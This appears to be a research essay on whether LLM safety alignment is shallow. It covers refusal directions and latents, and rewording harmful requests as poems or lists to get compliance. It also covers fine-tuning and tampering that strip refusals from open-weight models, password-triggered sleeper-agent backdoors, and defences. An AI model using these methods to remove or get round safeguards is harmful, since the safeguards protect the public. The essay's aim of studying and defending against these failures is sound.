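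Even when a model continues a harmful answer, its activations can show that the content is harmful. Zhang and colleagues inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's reply into the middle of responses. A linear classifier applied to the activations at these tokens separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. The inserted tokens also caused many models to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of a harmful answer, but with the inserted tokens it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

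Alignment can therefore be shallow in a model's outputs while the information needed for a refusal remains available throughout the response. This fits the finding by Minder and colleagues that many chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. But post-training may not have created that information, since a base model may also represent whether a text is harmful. Running the same kind of classifier on base models would help settle this.

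Newer training methods can also spread the effect of alignment over more tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged method raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to a decision. The effect of its safety training peaks around that decision rather than at the first token. The concentration in the first few tokens therefore seems to result from how developers usually train models rather than from a limit on what training can change.

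A count of chat-specific latents can't measure this kind of depth, because it doesn't show when in a response each latent matters. The patching experiments are more useful here, and they also suggest that the opening of the response is important.

### Layers and directions

A crosscoder trained on one layer also can't show how many layers alignment has changed. When researchers stitched Gemma 2 2B's chat layers into its base model, the combined model followed instructions with far fewer chat layers than it needed to name its true developer, though in the base model's blunt manner. It named the developer correctly only when the chat layers extended up to layer 20 to 25. With fewer, it answered OpenAI, possibly because the chat layers represented that the model was a chatbot and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from the pretraining data.

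If so, following instructions and naming the right developer depend on different layers. The developer's name is also a fact, although a very small one, and not a format. But stitching gives the base layers activations unlike any they received in training, and this mismatch may have caused the wrong answer. Putting only layers 20 to 25 of the chat model into the base model would be a useful check.

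Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. Later work has found more than one, including the separate refusal latents that Minder and colleagues describe. A behaviour can be controlled by far fewer directions than the number of latents involved, because a single direction can combine many features. If 64 perpendicular latents contributed equally to a refusal direction, each would account for 1/64 of its squared length, or about 1.6%. Suppressing the whole direction could then stop the model from refusing, even though suppressing any one latent would do little.

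### How widely safety training generalises

Safety training can also be shallow in that its effect depends on how a user words a request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests and removed words that only specified a style, such as "create a list of". Of the 36 chat models they tested, 32 complied more often with the original requests than with the shortened ones. One Mistral model refused when given only the name of a category of chemical weapons, but complied when asked for a list of them.

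The comparison is slightly unfair, because a model given a bare phrase may not know what the user wants. However, the effect also appeared in a separate test with artificial style patterns. It had no significant correlation with a model's size or release date.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's chat model on several versions of the same 1,000 harmless instructions, some asking for lists and others for poems. Every version made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and the increase was largest when the request had the same style as the training data. For example, training on harmless requests for poems made the model especially likely to write harmful poems.

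Adding safety examples in the same style largely prevented this. In a larger experiment with 10,000 harmless poem requests, compliance with harmful poem requests rose by 39.4 percentage points. It still rose by 16.6 points when ordinary safety examples were mixed in, but fell by 1.5 points with just 50 safety examples in the form of poem requests. The model could evidently still distinguish harmful poem requests from harmless ones, but needed examples to keep connecting that distinction to a refusal.

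Changing the style of requests is enough to weaken the model's safety, but this doesn't clearly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that alignment teaches the format of responses. The model could instead have learned a rule about which requests to refuse, but learned it badly.

The labels on Gemma's refusal latents don't show how widely each one applies. One could test this by giving the model the same dangerous request as a question, a list and a poem, and measuring the activation of the latent for dangerous instructions each time. If the activation fell sharply for the poem, the latent would depend on wording as well as harm. If the activation stayed the same but the model complied, the failure would be in how later layers use the latent.

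Xiao and colleagues also compared ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning, which helps show which kind of depth matters most. When they froze the layers that an earlier method identified as important for safety, Llama's compliance with harmful poem requests still rose by 25.3 points. The increase was only 0.6 points when they used a method from Qi and colleagues that restricts how much the predictions for the first few tokens can change. This method kept the increase below 3 points in 17 of 18 combinations of model and style.

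Protecting the first few tokens seems to work much better than protecting particular layers, at least for harmless fine-tuning, although the earlier method may have chosen the wrong layers. Protecting the tokens also often reduced how much of the new style the models learned.

### From few latents to easy removal

Even if a chat model has only 134 chat-only latents, suppressing them would remove its alignment only if they produce the aligned behaviour and nothing else in the model can produce it without them.

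The evidence for the first condition is mixed. In the patching experiments by Minder and colleagues, the more chat-specific latents accounted for much of the chat model's early behaviour, but that set contained 1,588 latents, not 134. The reconstruction error also accounted for a good deal of the behaviour. They added latents to the base model's activations instead of suppressing them in the chat model. Adding a latent can show that it helps produce a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it.

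If three latents each independently trigger a refusal for 90% of harmful requests, together they trigger one for 99.9%. With two of them suppressed, the model still refuses 90% of harmful requests. Gemma may have some backup of this kind, since at least two of its refusal latents fired on the question about building a bomb.

Alignment can also be fragile when it involves no new latents. If post-training only connects an existing feature for harm to an existing feature for declining, a little further training could weaken that connection. Gemma's refusals seem to work partly like this, because Galichin and colleagues suppressed most of them using latents from the base model's dictionary.

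Qi and colleagues found that six training steps on harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. Zhang and colleagues report that their method of detecting harm from activations still worked after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning meant to make models unsafe. Fine-tuning on harmful examples may therefore break the link between recognising harm and refusing, while leaving the recognition intact.

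A behaviour that takes little information to teach may still be hard to remove. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that adapting a pretrained model to a task often takes only a few kilobytes of information. But they measure this from the pretrained model and assume that the developer knows what to teach. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour starts from the finished model and may not know what it has learned.

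Suppose a developer trains a model to behave badly whenever it sees a password of 20 random lowercase letters. The password contains 20 × log₂ 26 ≈ 94 bits, or less than 12 bytes, but finding it by guessing would take about 10²⁸ attempts on average. Someone might remove the behaviour without knowing the password, but *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that ordinary safety training can fail to do this.

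| | Easy to remove | Hard to remove |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to teach** | Refusal of plainly harmful requests | Bad behaviour that only a hidden trigger activates |
| **Costly to teach** | Refusal in models with special training against tampering | No clear case in alignment |

The costs in the table are rough, and how hard a behaviour is to remove depends on who is trying. Someone who knows a sleeper agent's trigger can train against it directly. Anyone with the base model's weights can discard the alignment by going back to the base model, but they also lose everything useful that post-training taught.

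### Training against tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusal training withstands tampering. They subjected 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved fine-tuning. For each kind, they looked for the settings that made a model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. They then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering.

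Five of these models were versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training intended to make their safeguards more robust. The most successful defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

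Other defences worked better against weaker tampering. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score after a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though it gave little protection against the full-strength attack. Defences like this may stop people who make a limited attempt, but not someone who keeps trying.

Tampering can leave some of what post-training taught intact. Hossain and colleagues found that after tampering, chat versions of Llama 3 were slightly more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they gave better answers. For Qwen3, the post-trained versions were slightly less harmful than the base versions. All the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, both base and chat, reached worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

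The safety training left little lasting protection, but some of the training in how to answer well seems to have survived, at least in Llama 3. This isn't a fair test of which part is harder to remove, because people who tamper with a model want to keep its answers good. But it shows that evidence about refusal can't support the claim that alignment as a whole is removable.

### Whether models revert towards pretraining

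In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for this fragility that treats a language model as a way of compressing data. In their theorem, a model is fitted to a large pretraining dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a small amount of new data. As the new data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 10,000 times faster.

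They compare pretraining to a stiff spring and alignment to a loose one, joined end to end. Pulling on them applies the same force to both, but the loose one stretches much further.

In one set of experiments, researchers saved models at several points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training a model back towards an earlier version gave a lower loss than training forward in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The researchers conclude that moving back towards pretraining is easier. But the earlier versions' outputs might just be easier to predict. Subtracting the loss each version has on its own outputs would help to rule this out.

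For their other main result, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models with more safety training were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. They found a similar pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

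The theorem may not describe real training well, because it assumes that the model fits all the data at once. Developers train on pretraining data first and alignment data later, and the most recent data often has more influence on a neural network. The theory also can't explain all of the results on style. A general tendency to return to pretraining behaviour could make a model less safe after any fine-tuning, but it wouldn't explain why training on harmless poems makes the model especially likely to write harmful poems.

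The theory has still influenced later work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses it to argue that the riskiest fine-tuning examples are those whose target responses differ most from what the aligned model would predict, because they pull the model most strongly back towards pretraining.

If models do revert, that is evidence that alignment is easy to remove, but little evidence that it taught them only a format. Someone who learns a language for a few months may forget it quickly, even though they learned more than a style of speaking.

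### What developers can do

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can control how customers fine-tune it. For example, it can limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues found that when models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, this reduced the rate of harmful responses from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma 7B. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a related method that protects the tokens most associated with safety, such as "cannot" and "request". Developers can also add safety examples that match the style of a customer's data, or check the model's activations while it writes.

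Developers can't enforce any of these protections after releasing a model's weights, because users who fine-tune the model can leave them out. These users don't need to know which latents carry refusal. If the developer has also released the base model, users can start from a version that never had safety training.

Developers should therefore assume that people can remove refusals from an open-weight model, and should test what the model can do without them before deciding whether to release it. They should also be sceptical of defences that only their inventors have tested. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

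A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. If the origin claim is right and capabilities come mostly from pretraining, teaching a model to refuse leaves its dangerous capabilities in place. Ji and colleagues also suggest cleaning the pretraining data, although they consider it expensive. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal, so their results don't show how well cleaning the data would work. Someone could still try to teach the model the missing knowledge, but they would have to supply it themselves, so a few kilobytes might no longer be enough.
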